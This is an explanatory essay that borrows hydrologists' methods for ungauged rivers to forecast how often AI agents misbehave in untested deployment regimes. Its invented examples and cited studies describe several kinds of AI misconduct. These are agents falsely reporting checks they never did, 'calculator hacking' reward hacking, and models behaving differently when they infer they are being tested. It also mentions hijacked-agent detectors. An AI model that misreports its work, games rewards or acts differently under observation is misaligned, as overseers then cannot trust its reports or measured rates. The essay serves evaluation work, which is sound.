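# Predicting AI behavior in deployment regimes no evaluation has covered

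## The problem of forecasting where nothing has been measured

According to *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), only a few percent of the world's watersheds have a station that records how much water their rivers carry. People also build and live along the rivers that have none. An engineer designing a road bridge needs to know how much water will come down in a flood that has a 1 percent chance of happening in any given year, and a town downstream needs a warning some days before such a flood arrives. Neither can wait decades for a new station to collect enough records. Hydrologists therefore estimate the flow from other information about the river.

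Companies that build or use AI models face a similar problem. Suppose an electricity supplier wants to hand its incoming invoices to an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools as well as answering questions. The agent would compare each invoice with the purchase order and release payments of up to $5,000 without human approval. The model's developer has tested it as a customer-service assistant, where it falsely claimed to have checked something in 3 of every 1,000 conversations, and as a coding agent, where it did so in 8 of every 1,000 tasks. Nobody has tested it with invoices and a payment tool. (The example and all its numbers are invented.) At 20,000 invoices a month, the lower rate would mean 60 false claims and the higher one 160, but the true figure could fall outside that range.

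Forecasting the agent's behavior means putting a number on such claims before the agent starts work, and estimating how wrong that number may be. Hydrologists have worked on their version of this task for decades. They have tested their methods on rivers where they knew the answer, so they can say with some precision which methods work and where they fail.

### How hydrologists model a river and score the model

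A basin, or catchment, is the area of land that drains to one point on a river. Rain that falls there flows past that point unless it evaporates or seeps away underground. A gauge is a station that measures the river's flow at that point, and a basin without one is ungauged.

A rainfall–runoff model turns a record of rain into an estimate of flow. The simplest kind treats the whole basin as a leaking bucket. Rain fills the bucket, evaporation lowers it, and each day a fixed fraction *a* of the stored water *S* runs out into the river:

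flow today = *a* × *S*

*S* tomorrow = *S* + rain − evaporation − flow today

The fraction *a* is a parameter, a number that the equations leave open. Models in practical use have more of them, such as the temperature at which snow starts to melt. Their values strongly affect the predicted flow. Suppose a basin of 100 square kilometers holds enough water to cover it to a depth of 100 millimeters. If 10 percent of that runs out in a day, the river carries about 12 cubic meters per second. If 30 percent runs out, it carries about 35, which may be too much for a bridge that clears the smaller flow.

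Maps don't show the value of *a*, so where there is a gauge, the hydrologist estimates it by calibrating the model. She runs the model over past years with different values of *a*, compares each result with the recorded flow, and keeps the value that matches best. According to Nearing and colleagues, hydrological models typically need long data records from each watershed for this. Without a gauge, she can still run the model, but she has no record from which to tell whether 10 percent or 30 percent is right.

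To judge a calibrated model, hydrologists often use the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), which Nash and Sutcliffe introduced in 1970 in *River flow forecasting through conceptual models part I*:

NSE = 1 − Σ(observed flow − predicted flow)² ÷ Σ(observed flow − mean observed flow)²

The first sum is the model's squared error over the whole period. The second is the squared error of a forecaster who predicts the river's average flow every day. A perfect model scores 1, a model no better than the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below zero, with no lower limit. Suppose the gauge recorded flows of 2, 4, 9 and 5 on four days and the model predicted 3, 4, 7 and 5. The errors are 1, 0, 2 and 0, and their squares add up to 5. The mean observed flow is 5. The observations differ from it by 3, 1, 4 and 0, and the squares of those differences add up to 26. The NSE is 1 − 5/26, or 0.81.

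That may be a perfectly good model for managing a reservoir. It is less good for the bridge than it looks, because it predicted a peak of 7 and the river reached 9. Schaefli and Gupta (2007) caution more generally that scores built on squared errors are meaningful only relative to a reference value. The NSE uses the mean flow as its reference, which is easy to beat on a river that swells with snowmelt every spring. A forecast that repeats the usual flow for each calendar day can already score well there without using any information about this year's weather.

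NSE can't be calculated for an ungauged river, because the formula needs observed flows. Using another model's output instead would measure only how well the two models agree. *Historical hydrometric context and explainable multi-horizon evaluation of a GloFAS-derived discharge product* (2026) deals with this situation in Babahoyo, a flood-prone city in Ecuador for which the researchers obtained no continuous local flow series. They therefore claim only to reproduce the output of a global flood model, and leave open how well that output matches the river. The usual workaround is to treat some gauged rivers as ungauged, forecast their flow, and only then compare the forecasts with the withheld records.

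### The Prediction in Ungauged Basins decade

Even a country with many river gauges measures flow at few of the places that matter. The US Geological Survey (USGS), which began recording river flow in 1889, has at least one full year of continuous data from more than 24,000 gauges, of which more than 10,800 are active. *StreamStats* (2024), the agency's history of its web tool for estimating flow, says these gauges represent a very small portion of the sites for which somebody may need a figure. Since at least the early 1960s, USGS has filled the gaps with equations fitted to gauged basins. The equation for the 1-percent flood in one region of Oklahoma uses only two inputs, the area draining to the site and the mean annual precipitation. Both are descriptors, properties that can be known without measuring the outcome. Colorado's transportation department, which designs hundreds of bridges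 a year, uses the web tool mainly to estimate peak flows.

This kind of equation gives a design figure, such as the size of the 1-percent flood. To issue a flood warning, forecasters need the flow on particular days, which requires running a model that is traditionally calibrated against flow records. Many of the places most exposed to floods lack those records. Nearing and colleagues found that a country's gross domestic product correlates strongly with the amount of flow data publicly available from it.

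The International Association of Hydrological Sciences (IAHS) ran a program on this problem, called Prediction in Ungauged Basins (PUB), from 2003 to 2012. Its *PUB Science and Implementation Plan* (2003) gives three reasons for the program. The most widely used prediction tools relied on gauge data and ran into major difficulties where there was little or none, the need was most pressing in developing countries, and changes in climate and land use were adding to the uncertainty. Under the plan, a PUB prediction could not use local measurements of the quantity it predicted, which ruled out local calibration. The program aimed to find out how well existing models predicted in ungauged basins, with measures of their uncertainty, and to develop new models with less uncertainty.

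According to the plan's preface, hydrologists had argued hard over the program's scope. They settled on the common aim of reducing predictive uncertainty, which left room for almost any method. *Predictions in Ungauged Basins (PUB)*, IAHS's own short account of the decade, describes how the program in practice encouraged a move away from statistical analysis and calibrated models and towards a better understanding of the physical processes in a basin.

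The closing review, "A decade of Predictions in Ungauged Basins (PUB)" by Hrachowitz and colleagues, appeared in 2013. According to the IAHS summary, it found the initiative highly productive. Nearing and colleagues quote a much less favorable IAHS judgment from the end of the decade, that much of the success had come "in gauged rather than in ungauged basins", to the particular disadvantage of developing countries. They take this to mean that there was little progress on predicting in ungauged basins. The two judgments are compatible, because hydrologists came to understand more about how basins work and improved their models where gauge data could correct them, but prediction without a gauge remained largely unsolved.

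Flood forecasting for rivers without gauges has since improved. Nearing and colleagues, at Google and partner institutions, trained a single neural network on records from 5,680 gauges and tested it on gauges and years left out of its training. They compared it with the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), run by the European Commission's Copernicus service. For floods of a size that occurs every two years on average, the network did better than GloFAS at 70 percent of the gauges. Its forecasts five days ahead were about as reliable as GloFAS's estimates for the current day. If anything, the comparison gave GloFAS an advantage, because its scores included places and periods that its developers had used for calibration.

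The absolute scores are still modest. Nearing and colleagues report them as F1, which combines the share of predicted floods that happened with the share of actual floods that the model predicted. A perfect score is 1. For five-year floods, the network's average ranged from 0.21 in South America to 0.46 in the Southwest Pacific. To test whether poor performance could be predicted beforehand, the researchers used a second model to predict from descriptors such as drainage area and aridity whether the network would score above or below its average at a given gauge. The second model was right about 73 percent of the time, which offers limited help to a forecaster who will never see the true flow.

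### What an AI evaluation measures

In an evaluation, somebody gives a model a set of prompts or tasks and grades what it does. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) distinguishes what a model can do from how it is likely to behave in real use, and evaluations can measure either. A capability test of the invoice agent would show whether it can spot a duplicate invoice when it tries, but not how often it skips the comparison in ordinary use and reports it as done. Similarly, a test showing that a model can forge a purchase order would not show how often it would do so in real use, if ever.

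The second question calls for a behavior rate, the share of tasks or conversations in which a specified behavior occurs. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tracked 20 categories of misbehavior in ChatGPT, including sexual content that OpenAI disallows and deceiving the user about tool use. For each category, they wrote a fixed instruction for a grading model, which then labeled the last reply in every sampled conversation. The rate is the share the grader flags, so a different instruction would give a different rate for the same conversations. Williams and colleagues also note that the graders may be imperfect.

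The rates can be very low. "Calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (behavior that earns a model reward in training without doing what its developers wanted), occurred in GPT-5.4 at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000. A test of 1,000 ordinary conversations would probably have contained no cases.

A behavior rate is also specific to a model's deployment regime, a kind of use defined by its users, tasks, tools, permissions, stakes and oversight. If the electricity supplier raises the agent's payment limit, or removes the clerk who reviews its work on Fridays, the regime changes and the old rate may no longer hold. An untested regime is one in which nobody has measured the model's behavior. The invoice agent is about to enter one, despite all its developer's testing.

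### Why evaluations leave regimes uncovered

Part of the reason is that evaluation suites are narrow. The first weakness of current practice that Williams and colleagues list is that tests may not cover all the uses that could induce misbehavior in a new model. People also can't write tests for behaviors that nobody has thought of. Calculator hacking, for example, was new in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later showed that an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed it before release.

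The prompts are also unrepresentative, mostly on purpose. Evaluators pick difficult, severe or adversarial cases to see how the model holds up under stress, which makes the resulting percentage hard to convert into a rate in deployment. Suppose the invoice agent makes a false claim on 20 percent of a set of trick invoices. If one real invoice in 50 resembles the tricks, those invoices will lead to false claims on 0.4 percent of all invoices. With the same test result, the figure drops to 0.004 percent if only one in 5,000 does.

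OpenAI keeps a set of prompts from real use that had led earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues tested whether results on this set predict if a given misbehavior will become more or less common with the next model. Among misbehaviors whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, predictions from the set got the direction right 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance. The figure covers only disallowed content, the one class for which the set exists, and it comes from researchers who were proposing an alternative. Still, the prompts came from real users, and invented scenarios would probably do no better.

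New tools and permissions create another kind of gap in evaluation coverage. An agent without a payment tool cannot pay an invoice twice, so testing it without the tool cannot show how often it would do so with one. Testing with the tool is hard because what the tool returns depends on things outside the conversation, such as a ledger or an inbox, which the evaluator has to reproduce. Williams and colleagues identify the realism of tool responses as a central challenge for their method.

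Even a very large sample can leave these gaps. Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, far more than an ordinary evaluation contains. For most of their experiments, they excluded business accounts, traffic through the programming interface that other companies build on, the coding agent Codex, and every conversation with a file attached. They say their estimates best represent the conversations that remained. An agent that a company builds to read attached invoices would fall outside that group because it uses the programming interface and because its conversations include files.

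### How far the comparison with rivers goes

The two problems line up as follows.

| Rivers | AI models |
|---|---|
| Basin: the land that drains to one point | Deployment regime: a kind of use |
| Flow at that point | Behavior rate |
| Gauge | Evaluation, or monitoring of real use |
| Ungauged basin | Untested regime |
| Descriptors: drainage area, slope, rainfall | Descriptors: tools, permissions, oversight |
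| Donor: a gauged basin from which a forecast borrows | Donor: a tested regime from which a forecast borrows |

Neither the hydrologists nor the OpenAI researchers draw this comparison. It is an inference from the similarity of the two tasks. It suggests methods to try, beginning with regionalization, the transfer of information from gauged basins to ungauged ones, but it is not evidence that any of them works on AI. Drainage area helps predict floods in Oklahoma because more land catches more rain. No known law relates an agent's list of permissions to the number of false claims it makes, so someone would have to show that a usable relation exists before relying on one.

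Hydrologists also have far more data to work with. Nearing and colleagues trained their network on 152,259 years of public data, an average of about 27 years per basin. The forecaster of the invoice agent has two tested regimes. Companies keep most records of how people use their models private, so a forecaster outside the developer may not see even those two in any detail.

Records of AI behavior also go out of date quickly. A basin's slopes and soils change slowly enough for a flow record from the 1990s to remain useful, although changes in climate and land use, a valid concern in the PUB plan, can make it less so. AI models are replaced much sooner. Williams and colleagues drew their conversations from four successive GPT-5-series deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. Putting a new model into an old regime is rather like replacing a basin's soil and rock while keeping its boundary.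 The old record can still be useful, since GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories. But a new release can also bring a behavior with no record at all, as happened with calculator hacking.

Users also change their behavior in response to a model. A supplier who discovers that the invoice agent approves anything marked "urgent" will mark more invoices that way, and the rate measured in the first week will no longer hold in the third month. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which regenerates a single reply in a recorded conversation, may miss this kind of mutual adjustment. In preliminary experiments, they gained little by simulating further turns. That result is mildly reassuring for chat, where people were already used to earlier models, but less so for a regime whose users have never encountered the agent.

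An AI model sometimes infers that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result, so the rate of a behavior measured in an evaluation may be accurate for tests but wrong for deployment.

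## Describe the new regime and rehearse the forecast on held-out ones

The invoice agent has been tested in only two regimes, too few to practice forecasting on, so this section uses another invented agent with more records, also invented. The company that runs this agent has counted how often it reports doing a check that it never did. Per 10,000 tasks, this happened 20 times in supervised coding, 5 times in customer support, 40 times in sandboxed research (where the agent works on files isolated from every other system) and 80 times in unattended data cleaning. The company now wants the agent to administer live payment records with nobody watching. Before the company can forecast the rate for that job, it has to decide exactly what the job is and what it will count.

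### Writing down the regime

"Unattended administration of live payment records" could mean correcting misspelled names, or it could mean sending somebody's salary to a new bank account. A fuller description might look like this:

| Item | The payment regime |
|---|---|
| Users | Twelve clerks in the accounts department, who send written requests |
| Task length | About 30 steps, with no human turn in between |
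| Tools | The payment database, a bank-account lookup, internal email |
| Permissions | Can change names, account numbers and amounts; cannot release a payment |
| Reversibility | A clerk can undo a change until the nightly payment run, but not afterwards |
| Oversight | Nobody reviews a change before it takes effect; a clerk reads 50 logs a week |
| Behavior to forecast | The agent reports a check as done, and the log contains no such check |

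Every row but the last is a descriptor. The forecaster fills in the same rows for the four tested regimes and looks for differences from the new one. For example, data cleaning is the only one of the four that also ran unattended, and none of the four let the agent alter records that determine who gets paid.

Task length could explain the difference between the rates the company measured. Suppose the agent fakes any single check with probability *p*, and a task contains *n* checks. The chance of at least one false report in the task is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about *n* × *p* when *n* × *p* is small. If *p* is 5 in 10,000, a support conversation with one check has a rate of 5 per 10,000, and a data-cleaning job with 16 checks has a rate of about 80. These match the measured rates, so the agent may be just as honest when it works unattended but have more checks to do in each task. The company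 can test this by recording the number of checks in each task.

The behavior needs the most exact wording. If the bank lookup times out and the agent writes "account verified", that presumably counts. If the agent looks up the wrong account and truthfully reports the result, graders could disagree about whether it counts. The company should decide such cases once and give its graders the same instruction in all five regimes. Otherwise, part of the gap between 5 and 80 may come from inconsistent grading.

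It also helps to note which of these facts the agent can know. The clerk who reads 50 logs a week will catch some false reports, but she can't deter any if the agent has no evidence that she exists.

### Klemeš's four tests

If the company only averaged the four known rates, it would not know how far to trust the result. Hydrologists find this out by testing their models on withheld records. *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models* (Klemeš, 1986) arranges four such hold-out tests in a hierarchy.

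The easiest test changes only the period. A hydrologist with 30 years of records from basin A calibrates her model on the first 20 and predicts the last 10. This split-sample test suits a model that will fill gaps in the same river's record. If she wants to use the model on a river without a gauge, she should change the basin instead. She calibrates on A, predicts the flow in a similar basin B without using B's record, checks the prediction against that record, and then swaps the two basins. If the model will project flow under a different climate, she sorts A's record by rainfall, calibrates on the wet years and predicts the dry ones, or the reverse. A model for an ungauged river in a changing climate needs the hardest test, which changes both basin and climate. For example, she calibrates on wet years in A and predicts dry years in B.

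The scheme's rule is that a test should be as difficult as the model's intended use, in conditions as close as possible to that use. Klemeš wrote that the scheme contained no original ideas, and that even complete success was necessary but not sufficient for trusting a model. A model that predicts basin B well may still fail in basin C, where rain drains into limestone caves.

Andréassian, Perrin and colleagues (2009) reported in *HESS Opinions "Crash tests for a standardized evaluation of hydrological models"* that more than 20 years later, only the first test, the split-sample test, was in standard use. They also published a colleague's results from running one model through all four tests on 600 French basins. The scores are Nash–Sutcliffe efficiencies, calculated on the square root of flow so that large floods count for less.

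| Test | Median score | A quarter of basins scored below |
|---|---|---|
| Another period | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Contrasting climate | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Another basin | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| Another basin and contrasting climate | 0.54 | 0.16 |

Someone who ran only the split-sample test would have expected a score of about 0.80 at an ungauged river, but the typical score was 0.55. At one river in four, the model would have been little better than a forecast of the average flow. Nearly all of the drop came from moving the model to a different basin.

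Andréassian and colleagues suspect that such disappointing results discourage modelers from using the tests. Klemeš (2009), in an *Interactive comment* on their article, agreed with their argument but expected modelers, especially those with a product to market, to keep avoiding the tests because they "know only too well that they would not pass". A company that sells safety forecasts for AI agents would be tempted to avoid such tests for the same reason.

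According to Andréassian and colleagues, many hydrologists believe that a model has to suit its own climate or region, so its failure elsewhere is no surprise. This is a more respectable reason to skip the harder tests. It is a fair defense of a model used only where it was calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone who needs a forecast for a place without records.

The easier tests can also hide differences between methods. *Operational validation and intercomparison of different types of hydrological models* (Refsgaard and Knudsen, 1996) applied Klemeš's scheme to three models of very different complexity on three basins in Zimbabwe. All three performed equally well when calibrated on at least one year of local data. Without local data, the distributed models, which divide a basin into parts, did marginally better. Three basins are too few to settle which kind of model is best, but the result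 suggests that even one year of measurements is valuable.

Klemeš wrote about rivers, and carrying his tests over to AI is an inference. For the agent, they might look like this:

| Change | Rehearsal for the agent |
|---|---|
| Another period | Forecast this month's false reports in coding from last month's |
| Another regime | Forecast sandboxed research from supervised coding |
| Contrasting conditions | Forecast coding without a reviewer from coding with one |
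| Both | Forecast unattended data cleaning from supervised coding |

The payment job is a new regime with less supervision than most of the old ones, so Klemeš's rule requires the last kind of test. A team that tests the agent on another batch of coding tasks and finds the same rate as before has passed only the first kind.

### When the conditions change

In the French scores, a contrasting climate seems to hardly matter, perhaps partly because the climates tested did not differ much. Nicolle, Andréassian and colleagues point out in *Technical Note – RAT* that past records limit this kind of test, because the climate varied far less in them than it may in the future.

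Southeast Australia has unusually variable rainfall, and Coron, Andréassian and colleagues (2012), in *Crash testing hydrological models in contrasted climate conditions*, used 216 basins there to test three models. Most of the records ran from 1974 to 2006. The researchers calibrated each model on every ten-year stretch of a basin's record and then predicted every other stretch that did not overlap with it, which gave up to 156 tests per basin. For each test, they calculated how much accuracy the transfer had cost:

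loss = (error with borrowed parameters ÷ error with parameters fitted to the test period itself) − 1

A loss of 0.2 means borrowing raised the error by 20 percent. The same model appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so its general weaknesses largely cancel out.

The typical loss was 18 to 20 percent between periods with similar average rainfall. When the calibration period was 15 percent wetter than the test period, the loss rose to about 30 percent for two of the models and 40 percent for the third. Differences in temperature had no comparable effect. The models' predictions of total water volume were also off by about 20 percent when average rainfall differed by 10 to 20 percent and potential evaporation differed slightly. The models consistently predicted too much flow when the calibration period was wetter than the test period, and too little when it was drier.

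Individual basins varied widely around these averages. On the Rose River, Coron and colleagues got similar predictions whether they calibrated on wet or dry decades. On Pranjip Creek, the predictions spread widely, and their order from highest to lowest almost matched the order of the rainfall differences. The researchers mostly failed to relate this sensitivity to properties of the basins, though the worst cases tended to be basins where little of the rain reaches the river.

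An ordinary contrasting-climate test requires the hydrologist to guess beforehand which condition matters. Coron and colleagues instead ran every combination and looked afterwards, which is how they found that rainfall mattered more than temperature. A company with enough tested regimes could do the same with each row of its description, for example by forecasting the unattended regimes from the attended ones, or the long tasks from the short ones. If supervision affects false reports at all consistently, forecasts of unsupervised work based on supervised work will tend to err in the same direction.

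All of this assumes that a basin responds to a given amount of rain as it did before. In a 2021 *Science* paper, Tim Peterson and colleagues tested that assumption in the Australian state of Victoria after a roughly decade-long drought. According to Monash University's *Victoria's water catchments may not recover from drought*, they studied rainfall and flow at 161 basins with more than 30 years of data and no dams or water extraction upstream. After the drought ended, 37 percent of the basins had not recovered. The rain had returned, but a smaller share of it reached the river. In Monash Lens' *Uneven flow*, Peterson calls the drought "a fantastic natural experiment" because almost a decade of records followed it.

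Sorting earlier years into wet and dry would not have revealed this. Most of the records Coron and colleagues used stop in 2006, before the drought ended, so they contain no recovery to test. An agent's regime could change in a similar way. Suppose reviewers stop reading its logs during a busy quarter, and the notes it saves for itself fill up with shortcuts. The company then brings back the old review schedule. Every row of the description now matches last year's, but the shortcuts are still in the notes, so the rate may not return to last year's level.

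### Random prompts and whole regimes

A test on unseen basins can be easier than it looks. If a hydrologist withholds one gauge in ten at random, most of the withheld gauges still have neighbors in the data, some of them on the same river, so her forecast only has to interpolate between known points. It has to extrapolate beyond them if she withholds every gauge in a region. Feng and colleagues (2023) ran both kinds of test to compare neural networks with hybrid models. Random withholding is the right rehearsal for a country with many gauges and a few gaps, but regional withholding is better if the country has no gauges.

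Suppose the company has 10,000 graded tasks from each of the agent's four regimes. If it withholds a random half of each regime's tasks and forecasts the rate in that half from the rate in the other, the two rates will differ only by chance, so the forecast will look excellent. But the company has no graded tasks from the payment regime. To rehearse forecasting the payment regime, it has to withhold all 10,000 coding tasks and forecast their rate from the support, research and data-cleaning tasks.

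AI researchers have begun to test their methods this way. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests classifiers that try to recognize malicious prompts. The researchers train a classifier on all but one of a set of datasets, score it on the one left out, and repeat this for each dataset. They took this procedure from other areas of machine learning and present its use on prompt attacks as new. They also compare it with withholding an entire category of attack, which divides the same data more coarsely.

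Withholding a whole domain from training can change which method looks best. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) compares programs that try to detect when an attacker has taken control of an agent. The score is the probability that a detector ranks a random hijacked run above a random normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers withheld five domains in turn, including web, email and coding, along with all the tools belonging to each. One detector, a small neural network, fell to between 0.64 and 0.74. A second, simpler detector lost between 0.07 and 0.16 in three of the domains, and a third, simpler than both, lost nothing. The neural network clearly beat the second detector in four domains when the domain was included in training, but ranked below it in all five when the domain was withheld. The researchers treat that reversal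 as exploratory because they had not anticipated it in their analysis plan. Other detectors lost very little, and one that weighs the words in the record of a run stayed above 0.98. Withholding a domain therefore doesn't always produce bad scores, but it does identify the methods that depended on having seen that domain.

In a starker case, *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (2026) tried to predict the errors of world models, which are language models that simulate an environment so that an agent can train in it. The researchers fitted a predictor to 13,248 labeled examples from WebShop, a simulated online store, then used it unchanged in three other text-based environments. In all three, its accuracy was close to chance, and its probabilities were worse than those of a predictor fitted to just 2,048 examples from the environment itself. One reason may be that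 the errors were different. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, the world model mostly mistook successes for failures, while in WebShop it mostly mistook failures for successes.

Even so, the imported predictor did practically as well as the local one when the researchers used it in ALFWorld to select the cases that would most alter the agent's training signal. It did worse when they used it simply to find errors. A rehearsal should therefore score a forecast on what people will use it for. The payment company needs a rate, so a method fails if it ranks the company's regimes correctly but gets all the rates wrong by a factor of ten.

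A withheld regime can overlap with the training data more than one expects. *EarlyEval* (2026) tests a method that predicts, partway through an agent's run, how the run will end. An agent here is a model combined with a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and feeds back their results. The researchers withheld one agent at a time, but in one benchmark its model or scaffold could still appear in the training data as part of another agent. They therefore repeated the test, once after removing every run with the same model and once after removing every run with the same scaffold. The payment company should check for similar overlap. If half of its "research" tasks are really data cleaning in a sandbox, much of the data cleaning will stay in the training data even after the company withholds the tasks labeled as such.

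A supposedly held-out test can also include a little local data. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) trains a forecaster to predict, among other things, whether a language model will answer consistently when asked the same question again. When the researchers withheld one type of question from a dataset, the forecaster still predicted behavior on it better than two leading language models without such training. They also withheld whole datasets, and reported that training on the others improved the forecasts for every withheld one. But they measured that improvement after training the forecaster further on the withheld dataset, for up to about 600 steps. The Prediction in Ungauged Basins program's rules would count this as local calibration. The result is therefore good evidence that borrowing from other datasets helps when combined with a few local measurements, but much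 weaker evidence that borrowing is enough without them.

Records from a regime can improve forecasts about it, but a company entering an untested regime has none. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) has language models predict how much a proposed change will improve results in an AI research environment. It separates predictions based on records from the same environment from those based on records from other environments. Same-environment records improved the predicted ranking of the changes in all five environments, raising the rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, by an average of 0.27.

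The choice of method can leak information too. If a forecaster tries ten formulas on her four regimes and reports the errors of the best one, she has used the answers to choose it. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which compares ways of predicting how often a model will show a given behavior, guards against this by choosing the settings for each method on eight evaluations and then applying them unchanged to a ninth, on harmful actions by agents. Williams and colleagues similarly froze the predictions in their main analysis before looking at the withheld measurements.

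*Strangers to Themselves* also includes a simple baseline for any forecast to beat. One test measures how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user pushes back, with a separate rate for each academic subject. To predict the rates for Llama-3.3-70B, the researchers averaged other models' rates on each subject, without querying Llama. The correlation with Llama's actual rates was 0.37, which is weak but still informative. If the payment company has used an older agent on payment records, that agent's rate is another baseline to include.

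None of these studies forecasts how often an agent will misbehave in a deployment regime that nobody has tested. They give strong reasons to hold out whole regimes, but the company can't learn from them how large its own errors will be, so it has to measure those errors itself.

### Rehearsing the payment forecast

The simplest forecast for a withheld regime is the geometric mean of the other three, which is the cube root of the product of their rates. For customer support, that is the cube root of 20 × 40 × 80, or 40 per 10,000. The measured rate was 5, so the forecast was wrong by a factor of eight. This factor is the multiplicative error, the larger number divided by the smaller. Williams and colleagues also use it to score their forecasts. It penalizes a forecast of 40 for a true rate of 5 and a forecast of 5 for a true rate of 40 equally. The geometric mean suits this measure because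 it averages ratios, so one high rate doesn't dominate. Data cleaning alone accounts for more than half of the ordinary mean of the four rates, which is 36.

| Withheld regime | Measured rate | Forecast from the other three | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised coding | 20 | 25 | 1.3×, too high |
| Customer support | 5 | 40 | 8×, too high |
| Sandboxed research | 40 | 20 | 2×, too low |
| Unattended data cleaning | 80 | 16 | 5×, too low |

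The company's first forecast for payment records is 24 false reports per 10,000 tasks, the geometric mean of all four rates. The worst rehearsal was off by a factor of 8, so dividing and multiplying 24 by 8 gives a rough range of 3 to 190. If the agent handles 10,000 tasks a month, the company should be prepared for anything from about 3 false reports a month to about 6 a day.

The company should not call this range a confidence interval. Even if the payment regime and the four tested ones were five random draws from the same pool, each would be equally likely to be the hardest to predict from the rest, so the chance that the payment regime's error exceeds the other four would be about one in five. Lowering that chance to 5 percent would take at least 19 tested regimes. The four errors are also not independent, since any two of the forecasts share two donors. Nor is the payment regime a random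 draw, because the company picked it for business reasons, and it differs from all the others in ways that may matter.

Chance also affects the measured rates. If the support figure comes from 10,000 tasks, it is based on five false reports, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2 to 12 per 10,000. The error in that rehearsal would then be between about 3× and 20×.

The direction of the errors may be more useful to the company than their size. Nicolle and colleagues propose checking a river model by calculating its error in each year and seeing whether the error rises or falls with that year's temperature or rainfall. If it does, the model is handling that condition badly. The agent's forecasts were too high for coding and support, where a person follows the work, and too low for research and data cleaning, where the agent mostly works alone. Nobody will be watching the agent work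 on the payment records, so the forecast of 24 is more likely to be too low than too high.

That is a reasonable suspicion, but four regimes are too few to establish it. There are only three ways to divide four regimes into two pairs, so any descriptor that splits them evenly has a one-in-three chance of matching this pattern by accident. The forecaster has a table of descriptors to choose from, and another one, such as task length, might fit just as well.

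The rehearsal that withheld data cleaning is the closest to the payment job, because it forecast unattended work from regimes with more supervision. Its forecast was too low by a factor of five. The payment forecast does draw on data cleaning, but the geometric mean gives data cleaning no more weight than customer support, which resembles the payment job much less. Weighting regimes by their similarity to the payment job might improve the forecast, provided that the company can find a measure of similarity that proves reliable in the same rehearsals.

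## Borrow from tested regimes that resemble the new one

Hydrologists predict the flow of an ungauged river by borrowing information from gauged rivers, called donors, and they have compared methods for choosing donors on thousands of basins.

### Five ways to borrow a parameter

Parajka, Viglione and colleagues (2013), in *Comparative assessment of predictions in ungauged basins*, sort the methods into five groups. The leaking-bucket model shows how they differ. Suppose a hydrologist needs the daily fraction *a* for an ungauged basin with an average slope of 11 percent. She has already calibrated the model on three gauged basins in the region (all numbers are invented):

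| Gauged basin | Distance from the ungauged one | Average slope | Calibrated *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 km | 4% | 0.10 |
| B | 60 km | 12% | 0.30 |
| C | 40 km | 8% | 0.20 |

If she goes by spatial proximity, she copies the value from A, the nearest basin, and gets 0.10. For the 100-square-kilometer basin in the earlier example, that means a flow of 12 cubic meters per second. The method assumes that climate and landscape change gradually from place to place. It fails where they change abruptly, for example where one valley is granite and the next is limestone, and it is of little use when the nearest gauge is far away.

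If she goes by similarity, she copies the value of 0.30 from B, whose slope is closest, and gets a flow of 35. In practice, hydrologists compare several descriptors at once. They usually divide each difference by the descriptor's standard deviation, so that meters of elevation and millimeters of rain become comparable, and then take the root mean square. Among the studies that Parajka and colleagues reviewed, one used only the elevation of the basin's outlet, and another used seven descriptors, including area, slope, dryness and the share of woody vegetation. The method fails when the chosen descriptors leave out something important that governs the flow.

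She could also average over donors, which gives 0.20 and a flow of 23. Averaging relies on the donors' unusual features cancelling out. It predicts poorly when the ungauged basin is itself unusual, because an average is always close to typical.

With regression, she looks for a relation between *a* and the descriptors. In her three basins, *a* is exactly 0.025 times the slope in percent, so a slope of 11 percent gives 0.275 and a flow of 32. A model with more parameters needs a separate relation for each, and these are often hard to find reliably. Suppose one parameter sets the share of rain that evaporates and another the share that seeps underground. Flow records alone can't separate the two, since raising one and lowering the other leaves the flow unchanged. Each calibrated value is then partly arbitrary, and a line fitted through such values may not reflect a real relation. Copying a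 donor's whole parameter set avoids this problem because it keeps together values that worked together.

Regional calibration tries to solve the same problem by skipping the separate calibrations. The hydrologist assumes that *a* equals some number *b* times the slope, and adjusts *b* until the model matches all three flow records as well as possible. She no longer has to trust three uncertain values of *a*, but she still has to assume that slope is the right descriptor and that its relation to *a* is a straight line.

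The five methods use the same three gauges, and their answers run from 12 to 35 cubic meters per second.

### Why the basin matters more than the method

To find out which method works best, Parajka and colleagues collected 75 hold-out test results from 34 studies, covering 3,874 basins. The median NSE was 0.54 in arid regions, 0.64 in cold ones and 0.66 in humid ones. Across methods, the median ranged from 0.58 for spatial proximity to 0.66 for similarity, and most results for every method fell between 0.5 and 0.75. Scores varied more within each method than between methods.

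Spatial proximity ranked last partly because of where people used it. Ten of its 33 results come from one study of tropical and arid basins in northern Australia, with scores between 0.43 and 0.55. When researchers compared several methods in the same region, regression usually did worst. In regions with dense gauges, such as France and Austria, proximity was best or tied for best.

Parajka and colleagues also obtained results for 1,832 individual basins from nine of the studies. Scores fell steadily as the aridity index, the ratio of potential evaporation to rainfall, rose above 0.6. They were generally above 0.6 in humid basins and 0.5 or less in the more arid ones. The median score rose with basin size, from about 0.60 in basins under 300 square kilometers to about 0.80 in large ones. Proximity and similarity did best in humid basins, while similarity and regression were slightly ahead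 in arid ones. The researchers conclude that climate affects prediction quality more than the choice of method does. Their explanation is that arid regions vary more from place to place and that their rivers respond less proportionally to rain. A storm may produce no flow until the ground is saturated and a large flow after that.

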